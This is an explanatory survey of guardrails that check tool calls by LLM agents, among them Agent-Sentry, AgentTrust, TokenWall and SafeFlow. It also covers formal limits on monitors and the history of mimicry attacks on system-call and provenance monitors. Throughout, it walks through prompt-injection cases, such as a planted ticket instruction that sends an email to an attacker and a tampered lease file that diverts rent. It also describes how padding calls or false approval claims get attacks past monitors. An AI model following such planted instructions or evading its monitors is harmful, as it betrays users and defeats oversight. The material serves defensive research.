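For each of these calls, Agent-Sentry records which reading tools the agent has used, which action came before and where each argument came from. It finds an argument's origin by searching the user's message and earlier tool results for matching text. It sorts the resulting patterns into three graphs, one for patterns found only in harmless traces, one for those found only in attacks and one for those found in both.

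Agent-Sentry allows the agent's proposed action if its pattern has appeared only in harmless traces, and blocks it if the pattern has appeared only in attacks. It sends all other actions to the judge, including those with new patterns, which Praetor would block.

The judge receives the user's request, the names of the tools used so far and the name of the proposed tool. Its instructions list the high-risk tools and tell it to check whether the agent used one that the user didn't request. It reasons in at most 20 words and answers 0 for safe or 1 for a departure from the task. It never receives text that the agent has retrieved or, in the paper's worked examples, the arguments of the proposed call.

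That restriction can let an attack through, as Sequeira and colleagues show with a banking example. A user asks the agent to look up the rent in a lease file, check the bank balance and transfer the rent if there is enough money. An attacker has altered the file so that the payment goes to the attacker's account. The judge receives the same input as it would for an honest payment, and approves the transfer because the user asked for one.

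The second email to Hale would pass this judge for the same reason. The graphs might still stop it if addresses taken from tickets appeared only in attack traces. If the agent also took customers' addresses from tickets during harmless work, the pattern would be ambiguous and the judge would decide.

This ambiguity was common in the tests, which used 1,455 harmless traces and 5,278 attack traces. With graphs built from all of them, 22.6% of traces were ambiguous for an agent handling office work and 70.1% for an agent using the chat service Slack. Adding more traces did not reduce the ambiguity. For a banking agent, the share rose from 48.5% with half the traces to 61.6% with all of them, as further harmless traces turned out to follow the same patterns as attacks.

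The judge alone let through 19.0% of attacks and stopped about 9% of harmless traces. The full system let through 9.5% and stopped about 5%, but the testers had built its graphs from the same traces they tested it on. With graphs built from only half the traces, it let through 7.5% of attacks and stopped about 20% of harmless traces. An operator without a large collection of traces should therefore expect the system to stop far more than 5% of harmless traces.

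### A judge that can only escalate

Yang's AgentTrust v2 also begins with fixed checks. It receives each action as a record containing the action's type, tool, description, raw content and parameters, a session identifier and the time. The record has no separate field for the user's request, so whether the system's judge could distinguish the two emails to Hale depends on what else it receives about the session.

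AgentTrust first rewrites disguised shell commands in a standard form, then compares the action with 170 rules. If the rules don't settle the case, the judge returns a verdict, a reason and its confidence. In order of severity, the possible verdicts are:

- Allow: the action goes ahead.
- Warn: the action goes ahead, and the operator receives a caution.
- Review: the action waits for a person or a stronger automatic check.
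- Block: the action does not go ahead.

On familiar kinds of traffic, the judge can make the rules' verdict more severe but never more lenient, and only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the rules allow the email to Hale. If the judge's verdict is to block it, AgentTrust blocks the email at a confidence of 0.9 but lets it go out at 0.6.

An earlier version ran the judge on every action that the rules hadn't blocked and always took the more severe verdict, which raised the false positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. The threshold suppresses doubtful alarms, including correct ones. Yang had to set it by hand for each provider's models because OpenAI's judge flagged ambiguous actions more readily than Anthropic's judges did.

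The rules raise many false alarms of their own on traffic unlike the cases they were written for. On such traffic, AgentTrust lets the judge decide and treats the rules as advice. The operator therefore has to know which kind of traffic the agent is producing.

Yang also states as an invariant that AgentTrust never blocks a harmless action outright, although it may warn about one or send it for review. No design can guarantee this, because that would require identifying harmless actions with certainty. The evidence for the claim is a simulation of 45,000 actions in which AgentTrust blocked no harmless action outright. The simulation replayed verdicts from a much smaller collection, so it contained far fewer than 45,000 separate tests.

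### Why the cache of past verdicts failed

Reusing a judge's verdicts for similar actions saves the time and money of calling it again, but the reused verdicts were often wrong when Yang tested this on 98 actions whose danger depended on their destination, content or scope. For each action, a cache retrieved the most similar earlier one and returned the verdict on it. About 58% of these verdicts were right, roughly the same as giving the more common verdict every time. Comparing actions by meaning, using a small neural model, worked no better than comparing their wording. Using the cache only for its closest matches didn't help either, as no similarity cut-off gave 95% accuracy.

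The cache failed because retrieval confuses actions that look alike. Suppose the judge has approved the first email to Hale and the cache has saved that verdict. The second email has the same tool, recipient, subject and body, so the search returns the first email as a perfect match, and the cache approves the attack. A close match is usually good evidence, but here the search compares only features that the two emails share and misses the difference that matters.

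Adding the user's request to the search might not solve this, because the requests are also similar. Both ask the agent to summarise ticket 4417 and email the summary to someone. A cache could instead require an exact match on the action and its whole context. AgentTrust's first version had an exact cache, but this kind of cache saves work only when the same situation recurs. Yang concludes that a cache based on similarity "provably cannot" work, but more accurately describes the finding in the discussion of limitations as a result from one corpus.

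AgentTrust v2 still retrieves similar cases, but only as background for the judge, which decides the new case itself. At first, this raised accuracy on the 98 actions only from 70% without a memory to 72% with one, because the memory held the judge's own past verdicts and its mistakes were reused as precedents.

Yang then added a case to the memory only if two judges agreed on it. About 62% of cases qualified. The share of correct verdicts in the memory rose from 70% to 97%, and accuracy on the 98 actions rose to 84%. That is higher than the 79% achieved with a memory of verdicts known to be correct, which Yang had treated as the upper limit. The difference is about five actions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both judges were Anthropic models, so they may agree on the same mistakes.

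When the danger comes from a fixed string, AgentTrust doesn't need such a memory. Instead, it turns the judge's verdict into a new rule that handles later cases without calling the judge.

### A small auditor and a large arbiter

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Flow Firewall*, describe TokenWall, a guardrail for personal agents that keep their memory between sessions. TokenWall checks transfers of text, including tool calls, and represents each one as:

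```
f = (x, s, t, c, b)
```

Here x is the text, s is its source, t is its destination, or "sink", and b is the boundary that the text is about to cross. The runtime facts c include permissions and the trustworthiness of the source. TokenWall can act against Hale at two boundaries, first when the ticket is about to enter the agent's working context and again when the agent tries to send the email to the outside world.

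Each transfer first goes through a precheck with 13 fixed rules. Two of them can stop it immediately, one for attempts to reach private network addresses and the other for destructive or irreversible actions without authorisation. The other 11 detect things like contact details, external destinations and language meant to control the agent, and only pass their findings to the next stage.

The next stage is the auditor, a small language model (Qwen3-4B) that can run on the user's hardware. It reads a compact record of the transfer instead of the whole session. The record includes a short summary of what the agent's owner wants, which the software derives only from the owner's explicit requests and other trusted signals. The auditor can use a ticket as evidence of risk, but not as evidence of what the owner wants.

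The auditor can allow the transfer, rewrite it, refer it to a person or block it. It could rewrite Hale's ticket to remove the planted instruction and let the rest of the text through. If the instruction still got through, the auditor could compare Hale's address with the owner's request and refer the email to the employee.

The auditor also rates the transfer from 0 to 1 for risk, uncertainty, exploitability and impact, and rates how completely any rewrite removed the danger. Fixed thresholds then determine whether its decision is final. For example, a decision to allow the transfer is final only if the auditor rates the risk at no more than 0.20 and its uncertainty at no more than 0.25. A final decision to block it requires a risk rating of at least 0.75 and an uncertainty rating of no more than 0.30.

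Ambiguous cases and some serious ones, such as a change of recipient, go to a large arbiter model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The arbiter receives the original text, any rewritten version, the precheck's findings and the auditor's report. It decides whether the current version could still cause harm at its destination. If the auditor times out or returns a malformed report, TokenWall blocks the transfer.

When AgentTrust's judge is unsure about an action, the verdict from the rules stands, even if it is "allow". TokenWall instead has a stronger model examine any case its auditor is unsure about. This is safer against unfamiliar attacks, but it costs more and may send the owner's data to a remote model.

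Both approaches rely on a model's rating of its own certainty, and the evidence for such ratings is mixed. Wang and colleagues estimated how the auditor would have done without the arbiter on the attacks that reached it:

| Auditor's uncertainty | Attacks | Succeed with auditor alone | Succeed with full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 21 | 76.2% | 19.0% |
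| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 41 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

In this small sample, the auditor was more likely to be right when its uncertainty was very low. Above 0.2, the uncertainty rating did little to separate its correct judgments from its wrong ones. The table implies that at least 45 of the 88 attacks in the benchmark would have succeeded with the auditor alone. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed the arbiter in a separate test, only 20.4% succeeded, compared with 12.5% for the full system. The two calculations presumably differ in how they treat the cases that would have gone to the arbiter. The arbiter clearly helps, but it is unclear by how much.

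Rewriting also involves a tradeoff between stopping attacks and keeping harmless content. The auditor's rewrites preserved the harmless content in every harmless case tested but left a third of the attacks workable. The arbiter's left only 11.1% workable but unnecessarily deleted harmless content in 25% of cases.

### How much untrusted text the judge should read

A judge that reads everything the agent has read has the most evidence about an action, but it is also exposed to any instructions an attacker has planted there, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Agent-Sentry's judge reads only the user's request and the names of tools. Anthropic's judge falls in between, reading the arguments of tool calls but not their results. Those arguments can still contain an attacker's words. For example, the body of the email to Hale summarizes a ticket that Hale partly wrote.

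Withholding text from a judge makes an action's purpose hardest to determine when the user has left a decision to a document. Suppose the employee says, "Send the summary to the accountant named in the ticket." A judge that cannot read the ticket cannot tell whether Hale is that accountant. If it reads the ticket and finds a sentence naming Hale, it still has to work out who wrote that sentence, because an attacker could have planted it to make the email seem justified.

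Software can reduce the problem by giving the judge facts about the text instead of the text itself. In the original attack, the software would only need to report that the recipient's address came from the ticket and appears neither in the employee's message nor on the customer's account. The judge could then block the email without reading anything Hale wrote.

Knowing where data came from is not always enough. In the rent example, the recipient's account number comes from the lease file whether or not an attacker has altered the file. A record of earlier payments to the landlord, if one existed, could distinguish the two cases. Sequeira and colleagues suggest adding information such as the user's role and spending limits, which would help against some attacks but not one that sends the usual rent to the wrong account.

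Checking purpose is harder when several agents share a task. One agent might read a credentials file, another rewrite its contents and a third email the result, and each step might look reasonable by itself. If a judge treats the second agent's message as the user's request, the email will appear to be what the user wanted. The judge needs the original request and a record of how the work passed between the agents.

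*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the reading of text from the final decision. A language model examines the request and labels risks such as accessing credentials or sending data outside. Software passes those labels from agent to agent and holds back irreversible actions until it has assembled the whole workflow. It then applies fixed rules to decide whether to release each action. For example, it can block an external email if protected data has reached it.

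In SafeFlow, a model's explanation can supply evidence but cannot remove a label, so an attacker cannot clear an action just by persuading the model that it is harmless. The attacker could still benefit if the model failed to apply a label in the first place. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the reconstructed context can vary with the model's output, and that only the later steps are deterministic. Some rules also depend on whether an action was necessary for the user's task, so SafeFlow still needs a model to judge purpose.

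## What each kind of check can decide in principle

A guardrail has to decide whether to allow a tool call partway through a session, and usually it can only block the call. Researchers studying ordinary computer programs worked out what such a monitor can enforce years before language-model agents existed. Most of their results apply to judges as well as to structural rules, because they depend on the information available to the monitor and the actions it can take, not on how it reaches a verdict.

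### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an action

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in the current run. It can't wait to see whether a later step repairs a violation, because the program might end before that step comes. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

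```
σ ∉ P  ⇒  ∃i ∀τ:  σ[..i]τ ∉ P
```

Here P is the set of permitted traces, σ[..i] is the first i steps of the trace σ, and τ is any continuation. Of the temporal rules described earlier, "authenticate before reading account data" is a safety property, but "follow every search with a citation" is not.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton that enforces it needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and permits sending only in the first. It never leaves the second state, so the rule holds however many calls come between the read and an attempt to send. Like Agent-C's rules, this rule covers only the tools it names, so it must list every way of sending a message.

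Guardrails for agents usually block a single call and let the session continue. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of Schneider's result for this case. Ray's gate decides on each call before it runs and may consult outside tests, such as whether an email contains personal data. If those tests are always right, the gate can enforce a policy without blocking any permitted action exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the permitted traces. In practice, a judge would often have to supply the test results. The judge lets a policy mention more kinds of facts, but it doesn't let the gate enforce anything beyond safety properties.

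Monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back and insert new ones, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). Their monitor holds the program's actions while letting it carry on as if they had succeeded, then releases them once they form a permitted sequence, much as a database commits a transaction. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, the monitor can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray points out that an ordinary gate has no good option here. If it releases the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a session that would have complied.

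A monitor can't always hold back an action until it knows the whole sequence is safe. Ligatti and his co-authors give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email before it can continue, so the monitor has to send the email. SafeFlow, which holds irreversible actions until it has assembled the whole workflow, would have the same problem with any workflow that depends on an outsider's answer.

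A monitor may also be unable to enforce a deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" by refusing logins, but it can't enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", although that is also a safety property, because it can't make the delivery or stop the clock.

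### Policies that compare sessions

Schneider also noted that some security policies are not about individual runs at all. Whether secret information influences a program's output depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this point to agents. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are reasonable, but together they suggest that the confidential reason affected the choice. The policy requires, for any two runs t and u:

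```
request(t) = request(u)  ∧  authorised(t) = authorised(u)
     ⇒  disclosed(t) = disclosed(u)
```

"Authorised" is the information the assistant may use, in this case the free and busy slots. Any single run satisfies the condition when compared with itself, so a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violations.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with nine language models acting as judges, with 30 trials each. When the models saw the runs one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the violating pair. The ninth blocked something in three trials, compared with one trial on a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation every time and the other did so in 17 trials. The researchers built the scenarios to fit the theorem, so the results don't show how often such leaks occur in practice.

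The theorem leaves several options open. A monitor could block everything the assistant discloses after reading the reasons, though this would cause false alarms. An auditor could compare many runs, but the answer would be statistical because agents vary by chance. The simplest remedy is to show the assistant only the free and busy slots. The theorem doesn't affect ordinary intent checks in the same way. Pandey and colleagues classify "stay within the user's task" as a policy that a monitor can check on one run, given enough information. Hale's email belongs in that category.

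### When an attack can pass as permitted behaviour

An enforceable rule may still allow an attack. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) explain that an attacker can get around a monitor exactly when the monitor accepts at least one trace that achieves the attacker's goal.

M is usually much larger than the attack somebody first thought of, because the attacker can pad it with calls that don't affect the outcome. If the essential calls are M₁ to Mₙ and N is the set of harmless padding calls, Wagner and Soto write:

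```
M = N* M₁ N* M₂ N* … Mₙ N*
```

The star means "any number of these, including none".

For example, the ticket agent might have a rule, based only on tool names, that forbids `send_email` directly after `read_ticket`. The attacker wants the agent to read a ticket and later email its contents, so M₁ is `read_ticket` and M₂ is `send_email`. Any of the three tools can serve as padding. The trace `read_ticket, send_email` is in M but not in A. Adding a harmless `write_summary` between the two calls produces a trace that is in both M and A.

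A computer can find that trace automatically. Both sets are regular languages, which means that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise each of them. The rule's machine needs two working states, to record whether the latest call was a read. The attacker's needs three, for "nothing read", "ticket read" and "contents sent". A search program runs the two machines side by side and looks for a route to "contents sent" that never breaks the rule:

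| Call | Rule's machine | Attacker's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Latest call was not a read | Nothing read |
| `read_ticket` | Latest call was a read | Ticket read |
| `write_summary` | Latest call was not a read | Ticket read |
| `send_email` | Latest call was not a read | Contents sent |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of states and three possible calls from each, so the search examines at most 18 transitions. With *a* states in one machine, *m* in the other and *k* tools, it examines at most *a* × *m* × *k*, so the test takes polynomial time even though the number of possible traces is unlimited. If the search finds no route, none exists. Wagner and Soto used this method to find an attack sequence that a real monitor of system calls accepted.

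Their condition assumes that the attacker has taken over the program and can make any call. Someone who plants text in a ticket has less control, because the model has to follow the planted instruction and also make the padding calls. For agents, a non-empty intersection therefore shows that an attack could pass the rule, but not that an attacker can get the agent to carry it out. An empty intersection is more useful because it shows that the attacker can't reach that goal through the monitored tools, even with full control of the agent.

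Wagner and Soto advise keeping A as small as possible, but the work the ticket agent has to do limits how small A can be. Employees often want a summary by email, so any usable rule has to accept `read_ticket, write_summary, send_email`. Let B be the set of traces that legitimate work requires. If B and M share a trace, any rule that accepts all of B also accepts an attack. Choosing the permitted orders better can't solve this as long as the rule checks only the names of tools.

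### Adding a guard on the recipient

Wagner and Soto also advise monitoring arguments. Suppose the rule now allows emails only to an address on the customer's account. There are countless possible addresses, but the rule sorts them into two classes, so a finite machine can still represent it. Hale's goal requires a forbidden email, so A ∩ M is now empty for that goal, however much the sequence is padded.

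An attacker could still achieve other goals. A planted instruction could make the agent send the customer a false refund amount, which harms the customer even though the recipient is correct. An attacker who is also a customer could have the agent read somebody else's ticket and send the summary to the attacker's own registered address. To stop that, a rule would have to tie the recipient to the ticket, as Agent-C's rule ties an order to its owner. If the agent can also update account records, the attacker could have it change the registered address first. Each of these goals is a different M and needs its own test. The guard also blocks the employee's honest request to write to Hale the accountant.

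*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) describes this tradeoff for monitors that learn normal behaviour. An attack can pass if any of the behaviour the monitor accepts is unsafe. Recording more features of each action can reduce the unsafe behaviour it accepts, but the monitor then needs more training data and tends to raise more false alarms on legitimate behaviour it hasn't encountered. Praetor's results fit this pattern, since longer histories led it to block more harmless tasks.

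Automatic analysis also gets harder as rules become more expressive. Ray shows that analysis is still possible when rules keep a running total for each recipient that can only go up, though it may take a lot of computation. But if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and can test them for zero, no program can always determine whether a given rule would ever block anything.

### Surface twins and the errors they force

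The two emails to Hale are surface twins for any rule that reads only the order of tools. Suppose that a share p of the actions with some particular appearance is harmful. A rule that reads only this appearance must treat them all alike. If it allows them, it is wrong on a share p, and if it blocks them, it is wrong on 1 − p. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the rule blocks each action with probability q, its error rate is

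```
q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p
```

which lies between p and 1 − p. So the rule errs on at least min(p, 1 − p) of these actions. It also misses a share 1 − q of the attacks and blocks a share q of the harmless actions. Those two rates always add up to 100%, so any reduction in one raises the other by the same amount.

The argument holds only for a fixed set of facts. Imagine 100 emails, each sent after a summary, of which ten are harmful. A rule on order makes at least ten errors. Now let it read where the recipient's address came from:

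| Source of the address | Harmless | Harmful | Better verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's message | 84 | 1 | Allow | 1 |
| Ticket | 6 | 9 | Block | 6 |

The minimum falls from ten errors to seven. Suppose the six harmless addresses taken from tickets are the customers' own and appear on their accounts, while the nine harmful ones do not. A rule that also checks the accounts can let those six through, which leaves one error. In that case a dishonest employee typed a private address, and neither the source of the address nor its presence or absence on an account reveals the dishonesty.

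Extra facts can never raise this minimum, because a rule doesn't have to use them, but they don't always lower it. If 11 of the 20 addresses taken from tickets had been harmless and nine harmful, blocking that group would have caused more errors than allowing it, so the minimum would have stayed at ten.

### Is AgentTrust's limit structural?

Yang uses five pairs of actions to support the claim that rules cannot separate surface twins. In four of them, the actions differ in something that a rule could read:

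| Harmless and harmful versions | What could separate them | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics sent to a monitoring service; credentials sent to an attacker | Destination, source of the data | List of permitted destinations |
| Build file or stolen secrets sent to the same approved storage service | Path, source of the data | List of permitted paths; no uploads of secrets |
| Query for 100 rows; export of a whole table | Query, permissions it needs | Database account that cannot export |
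| Established software package; malicious lookalike | Package name | List of approved packages |
| Password or key read for debugging; same one read for theft | Purpose | None that reads only the command |

AgentTrust's record of an action has a field for parameters, including the destination host, so its rules could tell the first pair apart. The second pair is a good argument against trusting a destination just because it is on a list, but it doesn't rule out a narrower list or a label on the data. None of these rules is complete. An attacker might compromise an approved package, or extract a table through many small queries. The small queries would call for a limit on the total number of rows.

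Yang also wrote an extra set of rules, but it brought no improvement in three categories of threat. This is fair evidence that more patterns of the same kind wouldn't have helped. But AgentTrust's rules match text in an action's content and parameters, so the result is weak evidence about rules that track where data came from.

Only the last pair fully supports the claim. Its two commands can be identical strings, and Yang writes that "no function of that string can separate them". That is correct, but a judge that reads only the string is also a function of it, so it can't separate them either. A judge that also read the user's request might do better, and so might a rule that checked for an open fault report on the system concerned.

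The structural limit comes from missing information, not from the use of rules. Yang's examples show that rules do have a practical disadvantage, which is that someone has to anticipate which facts will matter and write down how to combine them. Deciding whether "send it to her accountant" refers to Hale requires an understanding of language that a fixed test on fields lacks.

### The same limit for judges

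Ray extends the argument to every kind of check. For a given set of information and a given rate of missed attacks, no rule, judge or combination of judges using only that information can reduce the rate of blocked harmless actions below a certain minimum.

To test whether judges use the information they get, Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. Both versions had the same call and the same instruction behind it, but the judge's input attributed the instruction to the user in one and to a tool's output in the other. Without that attribution, a judge can do no better than chance, which is 50%. With it, a 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter judge scored 50%. A one-line rule that read the same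 attribution would have separated every pair, but in a real system the hard part is getting a reliable attribution.

Sometimes the deciding fact isn't available yet. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers a harmless and a harmful situation in which the agent's whole context follows the same distribution until some later step. The model's internal activations depend only on the context and the model's weights, so they follow the same distribution too. Before that step, no monitor of the context or the activations can distinguish the two situations better than chance. The remedy is to fetch the missing fact before acting.

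Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on earlier calls. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. With no guardrail, the agent broke the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, there were still 20 violations, a difference that could be due to chance. With a structural rule that tracked the cumulative disclosure, there were no violations, and the rule blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

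### When the attacker writes the evidence

A judge with plenty of information can still fail if the attacker supplies that information. In terms of the twins argument, the attacker makes the harmful action look like part of a group in which nearly everything is harmless. Ray added a short false statement of administrator approval to the descriptions of 35 harmful requests. The share of requests missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges and showed no clear change for the other three. The judges read short descriptions of goals, not full sessions, and Ray tried only one statement in this test, so the figures don't show how far a determined attacker could get.

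Outside text can also make a monitor block legitimate work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a test of a monitor called AgentWatcher. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user's wishes, it flagged all 24 of each, so its verdicts no longer distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

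Structural rules have this problem whenever they read something an attacker can influence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal rules can discriminate better when they use relationships between calls or their timing, but that they then depend on trace content an attacker can write into. For example, a hijacked agent can call the `action_confirmed` tool in Agent-C's tests without asking anyone.

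## What system-call monitoring showed

In the 1990s, researchers began using learned sequence rules to detect break-ins by recording the order in which a program normally made requests to the operating system. Others soon found ways to get attacks past these monitors. Praetor applies the same kind of monitoring to tool calls, so the earlier work is evidence of how it might fare against a determined attacker, to the extent that agents resemble programs.

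### Learning a program's normal behaviour

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. Like a tool call, a system call has a name and arguments. For example, `open` takes the name of a file and a mode, such as read-only. An attacker who has taken over a program can do little harm to the rest of the machine without system calls, so they are a good place to look for attacks.

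Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took their approach from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Their monitor records short runs of calls while a program is healthy, then counts the patterns in later runs that it has never recorded. It ignores the calls' arguments and timing. In their worked example, a healthy program makes eight calls:

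```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

With a window of four calls, the monitor records which calls appear one, two and three places after each call:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
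| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | None |

If a new run has `open` in fourth place instead of `mmap`, four pairs don't match the table, including `open` followed directly by another `open`. A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs in total, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

Forrest and her co-authors tried windows of five, six and 11 calls on two Unix programs that run with full administrative rights, `sendmail`, which delivers email, and `lpr`, which prints files. To learn how `sendmail` normally behaves, they sent 112 test messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

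The database is so small because a program's fixed code makes the same calls at the same places. Calls repeat in the same order only over short distances, and Forrest and colleagues expected the complete sequence in any given run to be one that nobody had recorded before.

### What the monitor caught

The researchers then recorded four successful attacks, two failed ones and a harmless fault in which two mail accounts forward messages to each other forever. With a window of six, typical traces gave these results:

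| Trace | Mismatches | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack using a `sendmail` option to alter a file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log (four runs) | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 24 | 0.3% |
| Attack on `lpr` that overwrites a file | 12 | 1.4% |
| Failed attacks on `sendmail` (two) | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Forwarding loop | 58 | 1.8% |

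All the attacks produced mismatches, even though the monitor had no description of any attack. But the forwarding loop had a higher mismatch rate than two of the four successful attacks. The monitor detects unusual behaviour, some of which is harmless. The experiment also did not establish a false positive rate, because the researchers added every mismatch from their test messages to the database and had not yet tried the monitor on a busy mail server.

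The researchers expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, because the programs would still make their normal system calls. The equivalent for an AI agent is a dishonest employee who emails it to ask for a customer's file.

A later version, pH, ran inside the Linux kernel and responded to attacks by slowing the program down. It counted the mismatched runs among the last 128 calls and delayed the next call by 2ᵐ units of time, where m is that count. One mismatch delays the next call by two units, which a user would hardly notice, while 20 delay it by about a million. An attack that causes many mismatches could take hours or days, so the attacker's network connection would probably time out first.

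### Hiding an attack among normal calls

Wagner and Soto chose pH for their mimicry experiment because it was the only monitor of its kind whose source code they could obtain. They trained it on a file-transfer server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then picked an existing attack script more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it.

Next, they ran their automatic search for traces that both achieve the attacker's goal and pass the monitor. At first it found none, because three of the script's calls never appeared in the learned database and padding could not hide them. The researchers then rewrote the attack to avoid those calls. The original gave the attacker an interactive session with full rights, and the rewritten version would create an account with the same rights.

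For the rewritten version, the search found a trace with eight attack calls spread among about 128 calls with no effect. Wagner and Soto checked this trace against the learned database with a program stricter than pH and found no mismatches, so a more sensitive alarm threshold would not have helped. Finding the trace took a few hours once they had written the search program.

The first search supports the monitor, since pH did rule out the original attack. The second shows that this helps little when an attacker can reach a similar goal by other means. Wagner and Soto didn't build the trace into a working attack or run it against a machine protected by pH, and they tested only one script on one server program. They also assumed that the attacker could take over the program without making an unusual call and could predict the learned database. Their result shows that the monitor would accept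 a harmful trace, but not how often real attackers could produce one.

### The defenders' replies

In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008), a review of the first decade of this research, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji gave several reasons to think mimicry would be hard in practice. One is that normal behaviour differs between sites. Only 29% of the `lpr` sequences recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared at the University of New Mexico. An attacker who tailors a trace to one site may therefore set off an alarm at another.

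That figure probably overstates the protection. In later tests of pH, the same programs on three machines with the same version of the operating system differed, on average, in only 22–25% of their recorded pairs. An attacker also needs only one harmful trace built from the patterns the two databases share, and Wagner and Soto had suggested predicting a target's database in this way. The review concedes that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much diversity helps.

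The other replies concern the break-in. To make a precise series of calls, the attacker usually has to inject code into the running program, and not every vulnerability allows that. Some leave no room for the code needed to make 136 calls. The steps leading up to the takeover may also cause mismatches before the disguise begins, whereas Wagner and Soto assume that the takeover causes none.

Researchers weakened these replies by automating the attacks, using genetic algorithms, automatic analysis of program code, and model checking, which systematically explores what a monitor permits. Another group showed that an attacker could make the compromised program help disguise the attack. Forrest and colleagues accepted that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor if it is the only defence. They described a commercial product, Primary Response,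 that addressed this by adding a separate layer to prevent code injection.

### Arguments, program location and call stacks

Some attacks don't need padding because they leave the order of calls unchanged, so even a perfect record of normal sequences would not reveal them. Wagner and Soto pointed out that a monitor that ignores arguments can't distinguish opening a shared library to read it from opening the system's password file to change it. The 2008 review cites Chen and colleagues, who showed that such attacks are practical by manipulating the arguments of normal calls to gain extra privileges and then overwrite the password file.

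Several groups therefore added arguments to their monitors. Tandon and Chan combined learned rules on sequences with learned rules on arguments and detected more attacks, but their system ran four to ten times slower. Kruegel and colleagues modelled only the arguments, including the length of any text in them and the characters it contained. Their monitor was fast and worked well, mainly against buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved room for. Such data tends to look unusual, which made it easier to catch.

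Other monitors recorded where in the program each call came from, because the same call can be normal in one part of a program and suspicious in another. Forrest and colleagues report that a monitor of this kind by Sekar and colleagues caught more attacks with fewer false alarms, and learned normal behaviour about ten times faster, than one based on short sequences. Adding the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the call, improved detection and false-alarm rates further with no loss of speed.

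Another approach was to derive the permitted calls from the program's code, without watching it run. This avoids false alarms and leaves no learning period for an attacker to corrupt. But it permits everything the code can do, including functions that a site never uses but an attacker might exploit. Rules based on recorded behaviour are tighter, but they also block some legitimate actions.

The added complexity sometimes mattered less than the data. In one early comparison, results differed more between sets of traces than between methods of modelling them. The reviewers admitted that the choice of traces could easily skew a comparison, which is a good reason to be careful with benchmark results for Praetor and similar guardrails too.

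### Mimicry against provenance graphs

More recent monitors arrange system calls into a provenance graph, which links each program to the files, network connections and other programs it has interacted with. The graph can connect an action to a much earlier event, which a window of six calls cannot do. A machine-learning model then looks for parts of the graph that differ from normal activity.

In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) studied how five of these detectors simplify their graphs and designed disguises to exploit what each one discards. They added normal-looking activity around an attack without changing the attack itself. On more than 100 attack graphs, every disguised attack got past the detector being tested. Attacks could still evade detection when several detectors worked together.

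They also tried a general-purpose attack that uses reinforcement learning to find changes by trial and error. It ran for seven days against one of the simpler detectors and never succeeded. An attack designed around that detector's workings succeeded every time, so a developer who had tested only the general-purpose attack might have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust.

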